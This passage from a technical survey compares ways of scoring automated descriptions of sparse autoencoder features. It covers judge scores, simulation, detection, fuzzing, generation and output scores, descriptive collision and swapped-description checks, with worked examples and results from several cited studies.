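A trained method can also produce better descriptions than the ones it learned from. In Pepper and colleagues' test with Llama-3.3-70B, 70% of the texts a language model wrote to match their adapter's descriptions activated the feature, compared with 50% of those written to match the training labels. This may be because mistakes in individual labels partly cancel out over thousands of training examples. Li and colleagues' explainer also has a slightly higher simulator score than the references, 45.1 against 43.3.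 But the advantage depends on the test. When the task was to recognise which existing texts activate a feature, Pepper and colleagues' best adapter for Llama Scope only tied with the original labels, at 0.722. The judge score can't measure improvements on the reference, because it penalises any departure from it, including a correction.

### Reference Agreement and filtered test sets

One remedy is to remove unreliable references before testing. Meng and colleagues do this and then measure *Reference Agreement*, the percentage of features whose new description matches the reference, according to a judge. The judge is the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outputs only yes or no.

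The criteria for a match are generous. The judge should answer yes if the phrases are synonyms, overlap strongly, or have a strong direct association, or if one is a subset or superset of the other. It should answer no only if they are meaningfully unrelated. By these rules, "jazz musicians and concerts" fully matches "music", and "sunny weather and rain" probably matches "climate conditions". Li and colleagues' judge gives those pairs 0.75 and 0.5. The generous criteria would probably raise a retrieval baseline's score a great deal, so a Reference Agreement of 50% is hard to interpret without retrieval's score on the same features.

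The filter uses the same Qwen model and has two stages. In each, the model rates the consistency of the example texts and the specificity of the reference from 1 to 5, and decides whether the description fits each text. The first stage uses up to 12 texts and requires both ratings to be at least 3 and the description to fit at least 75% of the texts. The second stage uses up to eight texts and raises these thresholds to 4 and 87.5% (seven of eight texts). Features that pass meet the *training standard*. The *gold standard* requires both ratings to be 5. Meng and colleagues checked 50 of the pairs that passed and found them generally sound. This check covered the filter but not the judge's decisions about agreement.

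Using Qwen for both jobs creates another risk. If it consistently misjudges a type of description, it may approve a bad reference and later approve a prediction with the same mistake.

Meng and colleagues construct three non-overlapping test sets for each of two autoencoders for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. The table gives the Reference Agreement of their default explainer, which they trained on the larger autoencoder.

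| Test set | Features | Dictionary of 262k features | Dictionary of 65k features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training standard, whole dictionary | 1,000 | 52.3% | 64.4% |
| Gold standard, whole dictionary | 1,000 | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gold standard, low-numbered features | 200 | 80.5% | 56.5% |

The low-numbered features have their own set because these autoencoders are also trained to reconstruct activations from the early part of the dictionary alone, which gives those features priority. Meng and colleagues noticed that good descriptions were more common among these features.

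The choice of features can therefore matter more than the strictness of the filter. Switching from the training standard to the gold standard raises agreement by less than four points, which could be chance with samples of this size. Switching to low-numbered features raises it by 24 points in the larger dictionary but lowers it by about nine in the smaller one. A figure for Reference Agreement is hard to interpret unless the author states which features it covers.

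Filtering can also leave only a small part of the dictionary. Meng and colleagues trained on 24,000 or 48,000 pairs wherever enough passed the filter, but at layer 31 they had enough only for a set of 12,000. Including the 2,200 test features, fewer than 26,200 pairs can have passed there, which is under 10% of the dictionary's approximately 262,000 features and close to the 11.5% from their manual inspection. At layer 16, at least 50,200 passed, or 19%. A filtered score measures how well the method works on features with a clear pattern and a good existing description, and it can't be extended to the rest, many of which may have no coherent meaning.

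Even after filtering, the references are guesses that a language model made from examples, so Meng and colleagues don't treat agreement with them as proof of correctness. A match also doesn't show that a description distinguishes its feature from others, since many features can share one description, as McCann (2026) discusses in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

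### When to score against a reference

A reference-based score is a good way to test whether an explainer can replace an existing description pipeline, because the pipeline's output is then the intended target. It also takes little compute, since each description needs one short call to a language model and the model under study doesn't have to be run on any text.

Scoring against a reference description is a reasonable way to compare an explainer with retrieval, since both draw on the same collection of descriptions and neither has an obvious advantage in style. The comparison with SelfIE is less fair, because SelfIE has had no exposure to Neuronpedia's phrasing. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this disadvantage. All-layer retrieval scores much higher than SelfIE with the judge, 58.5 to 40.1, but slightly lower with the simulator, 33.7 to 36.4.

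The score is unsuitable for showing that a new method improves on its references. It also can't be computed for full activations and activation differences, which have no reference descriptions. Li and colleagues use only the simulator score for those.

It is best to compare an explainer with retrieval on both a random sample of features and a filtered one, and to report the share that passed the filter. The random sample is drawn from the whole dictionary, so it includes features with bad references. Filtering improves the references but probably leaves easier features. Any filtering of the training descriptions should apply to both methods. If the explainer trained on filtered descriptions while retrieval could still copy from unfiltered ones, part of the gap between their scores would come from data quality.

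## Scoring a description by the activations it predicts

A description can get a high judge score by repeating a mistake in the reference. Other scores avoid this problem by checking the description against the feature itself. A language model uses the description to predict, for example, which words activate the feature, and researchers compare the prediction with what happens inside the model under study.

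The scores differ in what the language model has to predict. Suppose each word is one token and a feature's activations on "The cold lake near Geneva" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. One candidate description is "lakes", and the other is "natural scenery", a broader phrase retrieved from a neighbouring feature.

### Simulation: predicting every activation

OpenAI researchers introduced simulation in 2023 to score descriptions of neurons. A language model, the simulator, receives the description and a text, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. To get the simulator score, Li and colleagues correlate these predictions with the true activations in each text $x$ and average the results:

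$$\text{score}(E)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a(x,t),\,\hat a(x,t,E)\big)\big]$$

Here $a(x,t)$ is the true activation on token $t$, and $\hat a(x,t,E)$ is the simulator's prediction from description $E$. Suppose the simulator makes these predictions:

| | The | cold | lake | near | Geneva | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted from "lakes" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
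| Predicted from "natural scenery" | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

To calculate the correlation, first subtract each row's mean. The true activations become (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) and the predictions from "lakes" become (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 4 + 4 + 48 + 4 + 0 = 60. The squares in the two rows add up to 48 and 80, so the correlation is

$$\frac{60}{\sqrt{48\times 80}}\approx 0.97$$

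The predictions from "natural scenery" become (−4, 1, 6, 1, −4). The products add up to 8 − 2 + 36 − 2 + 0 = 40 and the squares to 70, so the correlation is

$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{48\times 70}}\approx 0.69$$

With both descriptions, the simulator predicts the highest activation on "lake". The broader description scores lower because it also makes the simulator predict activation on "cold" and "near".

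Missing the weak activation on "Geneva" lowers the score of the description "lakes" by only 0.03, because correlation gives the most weight to large activations. A simulator that predicted 1 for "lake" and "Geneva" and 0 for every other word would be right about where the feature is active but would score only 0.79. The overall scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so predicting 1 for "lake" instead of 10 would still give 0.97.

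The score also depends on the choice of text. If the passage had another 100 tokens with true and predicted activations of zero, the score for "lakes" would stay at 0.97, but the score for "natural scenery" would rise from 0.69 to 0.79. Running the simulator on many texts takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test each description on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the feature most. Paulo and colleagues point out that this mixture biases the score towards strong activations.

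The score also depends on how a true activation is defined. Li and colleagues use the inner product of the feature's vector with the residual stream, which is rarely exactly zero. Suppose the inner product is +1 on half of the 100 extra tokens and −1 on the other half, for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. The score for "lakes" then falls from 0.97 to 0.61, although the description is as good as before. This may be one reason even reference descriptions have low simulator scores.

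### Detection and fuzzing: recognising texts and tokens

In *detection*, a language model reads the description and decides whether each of several texts activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues show the model five texts at a time. For their main comparisons, they test each description on 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that do not. They draw the activating texts equally from ten bands of activation strength, so a description that fits only the strongest examples scores lower.

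Detection uses yes-or-no questions because a feature is inactive on most tokens, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all. Detection also takes less compute than simulation, since the language model gives one short answer per text instead of a number for every token.

Detection doesn't test where in the text the feature is active. Either candidate description would lead to the right answer for "The cold lake near Geneva". The test would need a text about something such as a mountain forest with no lake to show that "natural scenery" is too broad.

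In *fuzzing*, the language model instead sees a text with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues make the incorrect examples by highlighting tokens on which the feature is inactive, in texts that do activate it. If "cold" is highlighted in the lake example, the correct answer is no. The description "lakes" leads to that answer, but "natural scenery" could easily lead to a yes.

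Using both scores helps show whether a description works for the right reason. One description, of a feature for feminine pronouns and nouns, scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another covered proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which includes most nouns. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Across 600 features, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.70 with simulation, while detection's was only 0.44. That makes sense because simulation and fuzzing both depend on finding the right tokens. (Paulo and colleagues also propose two other scores. One compares numerical representations of the description and the texts, and the other measures whether the description makes activating texts easier to predict. Their rank correlations with simulation were lower still, at 0.33 and 0.20.)

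Some researchers report detection as an F1 score, which combines *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of selected texts that really activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that the language model selects. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose 10 of 20 texts activate a feature. A broad description leads the language model to select all 10 along with five wrong ones, which gives a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. A narrow description leads it to select only three texts, all correct, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46. Selecting all 20 texts would give a higher F1 than the narrow description does, at 0.67, so being too broad can raise a description's score.

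### Generation: writing text that activates the feature

In generation scoring, a language model is given only the description and writes new texts that fit it. Researchers then run these texts through the model under study to see whether the feature becomes active. Pepper and colleagues ask for very short conversations that fit the description. They count a conversation as a hit if the feature is active on any token except the special one at the start, where Llama Scope features are often spuriously active. The *hit rate* is the share of conversations that are hits.

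He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule in *SAEExplainer*. (This is a different He from the first author of *Llama Scope*.) They generate ten sentences per description and count a sentence as a hit only if its activation is more than half the highest value Neuronpedia has recorded for the feature. If the highest value for the lake feature is 8, a sentence that mentions Geneva and reaches an activation of 2 is a hit for Pepper and colleagues but a miss for He and colleagues. The two sets of percentages therefore can't be compared directly.

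A narrow description can score very well on this test. If the lake feature responds to every lake, "Lake Geneva" is too narrow a description, but nearly all texts written about Lake Geneva would still activate the feature. The generation score doesn't measure how many other lakes the description leaves out.

One of He and colleagues' examples has this ambiguity. Their explainer described a feature as responding to film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing such titles gave an activation of 12.4, about four times the highest value on Neuronpedia. This is strong evidence that the word "Hates" matters, but because the sentence contained both the word and the titles, it doesn't show whether the feature also responds to the word outside film titles.

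Pepper and colleagues found that detection and generation often select different descriptions of the same feature. From an adapter's six candidates for one feature in Llama-3.3-70B, detection selected "Technical code documentation and explanatory text", which had an F1 of 0.86, but none of the texts written from it activated the feature. Generation selected "A CMake variable that holds the path to a library or executable" (CMake is a tool for building software). That description had an F1 of zero, but every text written from it activated the feature.

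That is one of the ten most extreme disagreements they list, from two adapters tested on 1,000 features each. They attribute it to a feature having a core of concepts that activate it reliably and a surrounding group that activates it less reliably. A broad description covers more of the surrounding group, which helps recall, while a specific one directs the writer to the core, which raises the hit rate.

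The *input score* is similar to generation scoring but more lenient. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) have a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. They record the highest activation in each sentence, and the description passes if the average is higher for the first group. Even one weak activation can be enough. If the first five sentences reach 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 and the other five all reach 0, the description passes, although its hit rate would be 20% under Pepper and colleagues' rule.

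### Output-based scoring: predicting what the model writes

The scores so far concern what activates a feature. A feature also affects what the model writes, which can differ from the text that activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. Together, these results suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A description based only on the activating texts would miss the feature's effect on what the model writes.

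Their *output score* tests a description as follows:

1. Give the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and have it continue each one while holding the feature at a high activation.
2. Repeat this at four strengths, which gives 12 short texts.
3. Do the same for two other features, picked at random.
4. Show a judge model the description and all three sets of texts, and ask which set matches.

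The description passes if the judge picks the set from the right feature. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The strength of each push matters, because a weak push may change nothing and a strong one can make the model repeat itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore adjust the strength for each feature until the push changes the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount.

Paulo and colleagues' version, *intervention scoring*, measures how much more likely the description seems to a language model after it reads text from the amplified model instead of ordinary text:

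$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(E\mid \text{amplified text})-\log p(E\mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

If amplifying the feature doubles the probability of the description, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. They found that many features that scored poorly on activating texts had effects that were easy to describe. One such feature led the model to write words about reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description.

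Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions written from activating texts with descriptions written from the tokens a feature promotes. The first kind usually had higher input scores and the second had higher output scores, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

Two features in the same layer with nearly identical decoder directions should push the model's output the same way, even if different texts activate them. Retrieval that copies a description from one to the other may therefore lower an output score less than an input score. But Neuronpedia's descriptions come mostly from activating texts, so even one copied from a very close neighbour may contain little information about the effect on the output.

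### Retrieval and SelfIE change places

Li and colleagues' results show how much the choice of score can matter:

| Source of description | Judge score | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| SelfIE, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| All-layer retrieval | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Reference descriptions | 100 by design | 43.3 |

Retrieval is 18.4 points ahead of SelfIE on the judge score and 2.7 points behind on the simulator score. Simulator scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and even the reference descriptions produce predictions that correlate with the true activations at only 0.43 on average.

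Phrasing must explain part of the reversal, because SelfIE's lack of exposure to Neuronpedia's style affects the simulator's score much less than the judge's. A copied phrase can also earn partial credit from the judge because it is related to the reference, but lead the simulator to predict activations on the wrong tokens.

The best-of-five rule could account for the rest. SelfIE's result depends heavily on how strongly the vector is scaled before it enters the prompt, so Li and colleagues tried five strengths and kept the best score, and they call the result an upper bound. If a feature's five scores vary independently around their mean and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the best will on average be 2.7 points above that mean, which would be enough to explain SelfIE's whole lead.

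The real variation is probably larger. In an example from Pepper and colleagues, untrained SelfIE's descriptions of one feature had hit rates of 0%, 17% and 3% at three strengths. With one attempt each, retrieval would probably beat SelfIE on both scores, though by much less on the simulator score. The judge score for SelfIE is an upper bound, so retrieval's true lead on that score is probably larger than 18.4 points.

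SelfIE gets 40% of the reference descriptions' score with the judge but 84% with the simulator, and this difference between the gaps doesn't depend on the best-of-five rule. A reader who saw only the judge score would conclude that SelfIE's descriptions are far worse than Neuronpedia's, when they are only somewhat worse at predicting activations.

### Detection and generation rank trained adapters differently

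Pepper and colleagues tested small trained adapters on held-out Llama Scope features. Two of the adapters learned from Llama Scope features and a third from features released by Goodfire, an AI company. All the methods had six candidates per feature:

| Source of description | Generation hit rate | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained SelfIE | 30.1% | 0.577 |
| Existing descriptions | 36.6% | 0.722 |
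| Existing descriptions plus five paraphrases | 41.1% | 0.712 |
| Larger adapter, trained on Llama Scope | 44.6% | 0.722 |
| Small adapter, trained on Llama Scope | 46.1% | 0.706 |
| Small adapter, trained on Goodfire features | 47.6% | 0.677 |

The larger adapter ties with the descriptions already on Neuronpedia on detection and beats them by eight percentage points on generation. The three adapters rank in opposite orders on the two scores. The adapter trained on Goodfire features has the highest hit rate in the table, but its F1 is clearly below that of the Neuronpedia descriptions.

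For each score, Pepper and colleagues pick whichever of the six candidates does best on it, so the description behind the 44.6% is often not the one behind the 0.722. The figures therefore don't show that one description per feature can do well on both tests, and someone who needs a single description for every feature should expect a lower result on at least one of them.

The hit rate also combines two kinds of improvement, since an adapter could describe features that the existing descriptions miss completely or write more reliable descriptions of features they already cover. Pepper and colleagues separately report *coverage*, the share of features that became active in at least one generated text. Coverage was 68.6% for the larger adapter and 67.8% for the existing descriptions with paraphrases, a difference small enough to be chance, so most of the gain seems to come from greater reliability.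 But for 87 of 3,243 features, no text written from the existing description or its paraphrases was a hit, while at least one adapter description succeeded ten times out of ten.

The tie on detection doesn't hold for every model. For Goodfire features in Llama-3.3-70B, the best adapter had an F1 of 0.760, against 0.673 for the existing descriptions. Adapters also did better on generation for these features. That test also used a larger language model to read the descriptions, and Paulo and colleagues found that scores are higher with larger readers, so F1 is hard to compare across the two models. Within each test, though, all methods used the same reader.

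### Generation, input and output scores in *SAEExplainer*

SAEExplainer is an explainer model that uses activations in training as well as testing. He et al. first train it on Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand new features, and another model writes four texts from each candidate. Further training teaches the explainer to prefer candidates whose texts activate the feature more strongly. After two such rounds, He et al. test it on 300 unseen features per layer.

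They compare it with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which come from GPT-4o mini, and with new ones that the site produced using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also include Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. These are the results for two of the six layers they tested, in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 27B:

| Source of description | Llama layer 15: generation | Input | Output | Gemma layer 22: generation | Input | Output |
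|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 31.2 | 41.7 | 70.7 | 10.2 | 27.0 | 35.3 |
| Neuronpedia, default | 33.9 | 49.0 | 69.3 | 16.2 | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 18.8 | 42.0 | 39.3 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 54.5 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 18.6 | 46.7 | 40.0 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 26.6 | 51.0 | 38.3 |

SAEExplainer has the highest generation score in all six layers and the highest input and output scores in five of them. Its lead varies by score; in Llama's layer 15, for example, it beats the default descriptions by 24.5 points on generation but only 6.7 on output.

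Using a stronger model to write the descriptions has a similar effect. In the same layer, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 raises the generation score by about 20 points and the output score by less than one. GPT-5 is better at finding the pattern in activating texts, but those texts contain limited evidence about how the feature affects the output.

The output scores for Gemma's layer 22 are close to the 33.3 expected from guessing. With 300 features, chance alone typically moves each score by almost three points. The default descriptions seem to contain no usable information about these features' effects, and those from the other sources do little better. The generation scores in that layer still clearly separate SAEExplainer from the other sources.

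SAEExplainer leads on generation partly because it was trained with a reward similar to the generation score. He et al. use different prompts for training and testing, but both reward descriptions that help a writer trigger the feature. For a feature about the Dart programming language, the explainer's description names specific libraries and classes. The test sentence repeats them almost word for word and produces an activation of 136, compared with a recorded maximum of 81.

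Raising this reward can lower the output score. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from two to six and then ten. The generation score rose each time and the output score fell. They attribute this to stronger selection for high activations, which makes the descriptions narrower.

The lead over GPT-5 is less certain than the lead over the default descriptions. In the significance test for Llama's layer 15, the generation gap is 5.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 9.7. But GPT-5's score is 52.5 in that test and 54.5 in the main results, which would reduce the gap to 3.9 points. The six-point gap on output has an interval from 0 to 12.

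### Choosing a score for the question

The best score depends on what someone wants to do with the description:

| Question | Suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader use the description to find texts that activate the feature? | Detection | Can favour broad descriptions |
| Can a reader find the right words within a text? | Fuzzing | Gives no credit for predicting strength |
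| Can a reader predict how active the feature is on each word? | Simulation | Expensive, and dominated by strong activations |
| Does the description name something that activates the feature? | Generation | Can favour narrow descriptions |
| Will amplifying the feature have the effect described? | Output-based scoring | Gives no direct evidence about what activates the feature |

Generation is also useful for features that are never active in the available texts. Detection, fuzzing and simulation need examples of the feature being active, but generation can create them. If the generated texts don't activate the feature, it is hard to tell whether the description is wrong or almost nothing activates the feature.

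Detection and generation make a good pair for comparing retrieval with a trained explainer because they tend to err in opposite directions. A description copied from a related feature may be good enough to separate activating texts from random ones, so detection could score retrieval too high. Generation should score it lower, since texts written about the related feature's concept will often fail to activate the feature being tested. Neither Pepper and colleagues nor He and colleagues include a retrieval baseline, so their results don't show how much better a trained method does than copying on these scores.

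A fair version of that comparison would give each method the same number of attempts and choose one description per feature before calculating either score. Pepper and colleagues instead choose a different description for each score, which measures how good a method can be when the user knows in advance what the description is for.

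## Checking that a score rewards the right description and not a merely plausible one

A description can be true of a feature and still fit many other features equally well. McCann calls this problem *descriptive collision* in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, and measured it on 722 features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had described these features by hand for an earlier project, Sparse Feature Circuits. (McCann lists 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features with one duplicate, which comes to 746 and leaves 24 unaccounted for.)

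The 722 features have 235 different descriptions. 593 features (82.1%) share a description with at least one other, and 101 are described as "plural nouns". The researchers' notes suggest that these 101 features do different things. Some are active in algebra or scientific writing, one is active mainly on objects in prepositional phrases, and some predict particular words such as "are" and "were".

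McCann reports an average of 3.07 features per description. This understates how many features typically share a description, because 129 of the 235 descriptions are assigned to only one feature. A randomly chosen feature probably belongs to one of the larger groups with the same description, and its group contains about 22 features on average.

### What copying could score

Collision matters for retrieval because a copied description can match the reference exactly only if two features share it. Suppose someone holds out each of the 722 features in turn, copies a description from the other 721, and counts exact matches:

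| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Copy from a random feature | about 3% |
| Always answer "plural nouns" | 14.0% |
| Perfect retrieval | 82.1% |

Always answering "plural nouns" is right for 101 of the 722 features (14%) without using their vectors. A retrieval baseline would have to score above 14% to show that similar vectors help. It could never score above 82.1%, because 129 features have unique descriptions that it couldn't copy from another feature. This limit doesn't apply to an explainer, which can write new descriptions.

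The constant answer scores higher with a judge that gives partial credit. Another 92 features have the descriptions "plural animate nouns", "plural inanimate nouns", "plural subjects" or "plural NPs" (noun phrases). If Li and colleagues' judge rated "plural nouns" a 4 for each of these, the constant answer would score 24 out of 100, even with no credit for the remaining features.

These percentages probably don't carry over to Llama Scope. The corpus is small and concentrated on grammar. Its 15 most common descriptions, which cover 45% of the features, all concern nouns, verbs, subjects or pronouns. McCann expects collision to be at least as common in machine-written descriptions, but did not measure it. Exact repeats could well be rarer in Neuronpedia's descriptions, because they are often longer than the three words typical of this corpus. But counting exact repeats misses paraphrases.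 McCann counts "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three separate descriptions, although they mean much the same thing and together cover 41 features. Anyone building a retrieval baseline already has the training descriptions and can count the exact repeats in minutes.

### How far a description narrows the choice

McCann also measures collision in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of possibilities. If there are $N$ features, and $n_a$ of them have description $a$, a description supplies on average

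$$I=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits about which feature it belongs to. The first term is the information needed to single out one feature among $N$. The sum is the average amount still missing after someone reads the description.

Suppose four features have the descriptions "lakes", "lakes", "rivers" and "cities". Identifying one of the four takes two bits. "Rivers" and "cities" each identify a single feature, but "lakes" leaves two candidates, so one bit is still missing. Half the features are described as "lakes", so an average of 0.5 bits is missing and the descriptions supply the other 1.5.

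Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the descriptions supply 6.65 of them, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits equal a choice among about seven equally likely features. The description "Plural nouns" accounts for about a third of the missing information, because 14% of the features share it and it leaves 6.66 bits unresolved for each of them. Even if the 235 descriptions were spread evenly across the features, they could supply at most log₂ 235, or 7.88 bits.

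This measure does not test whether the descriptions are true, since giving every feature a different random phrase would yield all 9.50 bits. It is useful only alongside a score that checks descriptions against activations.

### Telling a feature from its neighbours

Detection is one such score. McCann argues that it cannot reveal collision, and proves that two features get the same detection score if they have the same description and are active on exactly the same test texts. This follows because the score depends only on the description and the activations.

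The proposition supports a weaker conclusion than the one McCann draws. That test can't distinguish two features that are active on all the same texts, so giving them the same score isn't a mistake. The "plural nouns" features are a more realistic problem, but many of them are probably active on different texts, and detection can tell those apart if the test includes the right texts. For example, if a feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra, a sentence about cooking that contains plural nouns would show that the description "plural nouns" is too broad. McCann acknowledges that exact equality is a strong assumption and expects features with the same description to have similar detection scores in practice, but doesn't test this.

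McCann's *discrimination score* brings in the right texts deliberately. It works as follows:

1. Record which texts in a large collection activate each feature.
2. For the feature under test, find the $k$ features with the most similar activations. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.
3. For each of these neighbours, sample $m$ pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only the feature under test, and the other activates only the neighbour.
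4. Give a judge model the description, and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
5. Count the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that really activates it, and average over the neighbours.

Suppose the feature responds to lakes and its neighbour to rivers, and the judge sees one text that mentions a lake and another that mentions a river. Given the description "lakes", the judge might give the lake text 0.9 and the river text 0.2, which counts as a win. Given "bodies of water", it might give both texts 0.9. McCann says that a description that fits both features should score about 0.5, but the formula counts only strict wins, so a tie scores zero, the same as "rivers", which would lead the judge to the wrong text. Counting a tie as half a win would give "lakes" a score of 1, "bodies of water" 0.5 and "rivers" 0.

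This ordering makes the score well suited to testing retrieval, because a description copied from a neighbouring feature should do badly on texts that distinguish the two features, even if its judge score is fairly high.

However, if two features are active on exactly the same texts, there are no pairs to sample, so the score can't detect the case in McCann's own proposition. It also requires many judgments, 64 per feature with the suggested eight neighbours and four pairs for each. McCann gives pseudocode but no results, so we don't yet know how well real descriptions do on it.

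A proposal that requires less computation is to divide a description's detection score by the number of features that share the description. This lowers the scores of true descriptions when they apply to more than one feature. If two features both respond to lakes, and "lakes" has a detection accuracy of 0.95 for each, the adjusted score is 0.475. A nonsensical description that no other feature has would keep its chance-level accuracy of 0.5 and rank higher. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by adding a serial number to each description. Reporting the number of features that share a description separately from its score avoids both problems.

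### Broad descriptions and the choice of counterexamples

Detection often misses overly broad descriptions because random non-activating texts rarely include ones that the description wrongly fits. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of texts, and its description fits those texts plus an equal number of others. In 10,000 random texts, a language model using the description would select 200 with 50% precision. But in a test with 100 activating texts and 100 random non-activating ones, the description would wrongly fit only about one non-activating text. Accuracy would be about 99.5%, although the description fits twice as many texts as it should.

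Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turn this observation into a general test of scores. They begin with a neuron that responds to pets and six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The recall and precision figures are theirs, and F1 follows from them:

| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
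| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", and precision can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". F1 is highest for the right answer alone.

Oikarinen and colleagues then apply the same idea to real neurons in vision and language models. They start with labels that say which inputs contain the concept a neuron responds to. To imitate a description that is too narrow, they delete half of the positive labels at random. To imitate one that is too broad, they add random positive labels until there are twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases. The table shows the share of neurons for which some common scores did fall:

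| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for strong activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |

These results apply to most scores for feature descriptions. Simulation uses correlation, which passes both tests on ordinary inputs but often fails to detect overly broad descriptions on the usual mixture of random and strongly activating inputs. Detection with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts measures balanced accuracy, which has the same weakness. F1 passes here because the inputs occur at their natural frequencies. For the example feature that is active on 1% of texts, F1 would be 0.67 on ordinary texts but 0.995 on the balanced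 set.

Random labels are a crude imitation of real mistakes, but Oikarinen and colleagues got almost identical results when they replaced the random additions with real broader categories. They consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient. A score could pass both and still reward a description for some other irrelevant property.

If a feature is active on one text in a hundred thousand, testing its description on ordinary texts would require a very large sample. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead look for counterexamples among non-activating sentences that are similar to the activating ones, which expose overly broad descriptions more effectively. For a feature that responds to lakes, a sentence about a river would be a harder test of "bodies of water" than a sentence about tax law. Ma et al. also write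 descriptions in separate components for features that respond to several things, and refine descriptions over several rounds.

These counterexamples need not activate any particular feature, whereas McCann's must activate a specific neighbour. Similar sentences therefore better test whether a description is too broad in general, while McCann's pairs better test whether it fits a neighbour just as well. Each method could miss a mistake that the other catches. For example, a neighbour might share only the feature's choice of words, and texts on the same subject would then never separate the two.

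Counterexamples matter most when a description names something abstract. A feature that seems to represent step-by-step reasoning may instead respond to words such as "therefore". In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test for this by inserting tokens into other text to see whether they are enough to activate the feature, and by having a language model look for counterexamples. None of the features they tested proved to be a genuine reasoning feature. An ordinary detection test could easily have missed this, since texts that contain reasoning usually contain such words too.

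### Swapped descriptions

A more general check is to score a feature against another feature's description. A good scoring method should then give a score at chance. If the score stays high, it is measuring something other than the match between the feature and the description.

Oikarinen and colleagues test scoring methods on neurons whose function they already know, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They score every neuron with every description and check whether the correct pairs rank above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets close to 0. Correlation reaches 0.88 on ordinary inputs but only 0.66, about the same as recall, when half the inputs are strongly activating. Collisions complicate this ranking for autoencoder features, because a swapped description may be correct. If two features both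 have the reference "lakes", a high score for one with the other's description is not an error.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) reports a score that fails the swap badly. Shen's system predicts clinical trial outcomes, using the named features active on a trial's protocol as evidence. To test whether the names depend on having a sparse autoencoder, Shen applied the same procedure to three sets of directions in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: autoencoder features, individual coordinates of the activation vector (which Shen calls dense neurons), and random directions. A language model named each direction from example passages, then wrote new passages from the name. A new passage succeeded if it activated the direction to more than half of its maximum on the example passages.

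When the passages came from a different feature's name, autoencoder features succeeded 2–4% of the time. Neurons and random directions succeeded 36–66% of the time because they are active on almost any text. Without this check, someone could have mistaken a random direction's 60% success rate for evidence of a good name.

Other generation scores carry the same risk. The threshold that He and colleagues use is similar to Shen's, so it is probably safe for sparse features. Pepper and colleagues use a looser rule, so almost any description could get a high hit rate for a feature that is active on a large share of texts. The swapped hit rate would show how much of the score comes from such features.

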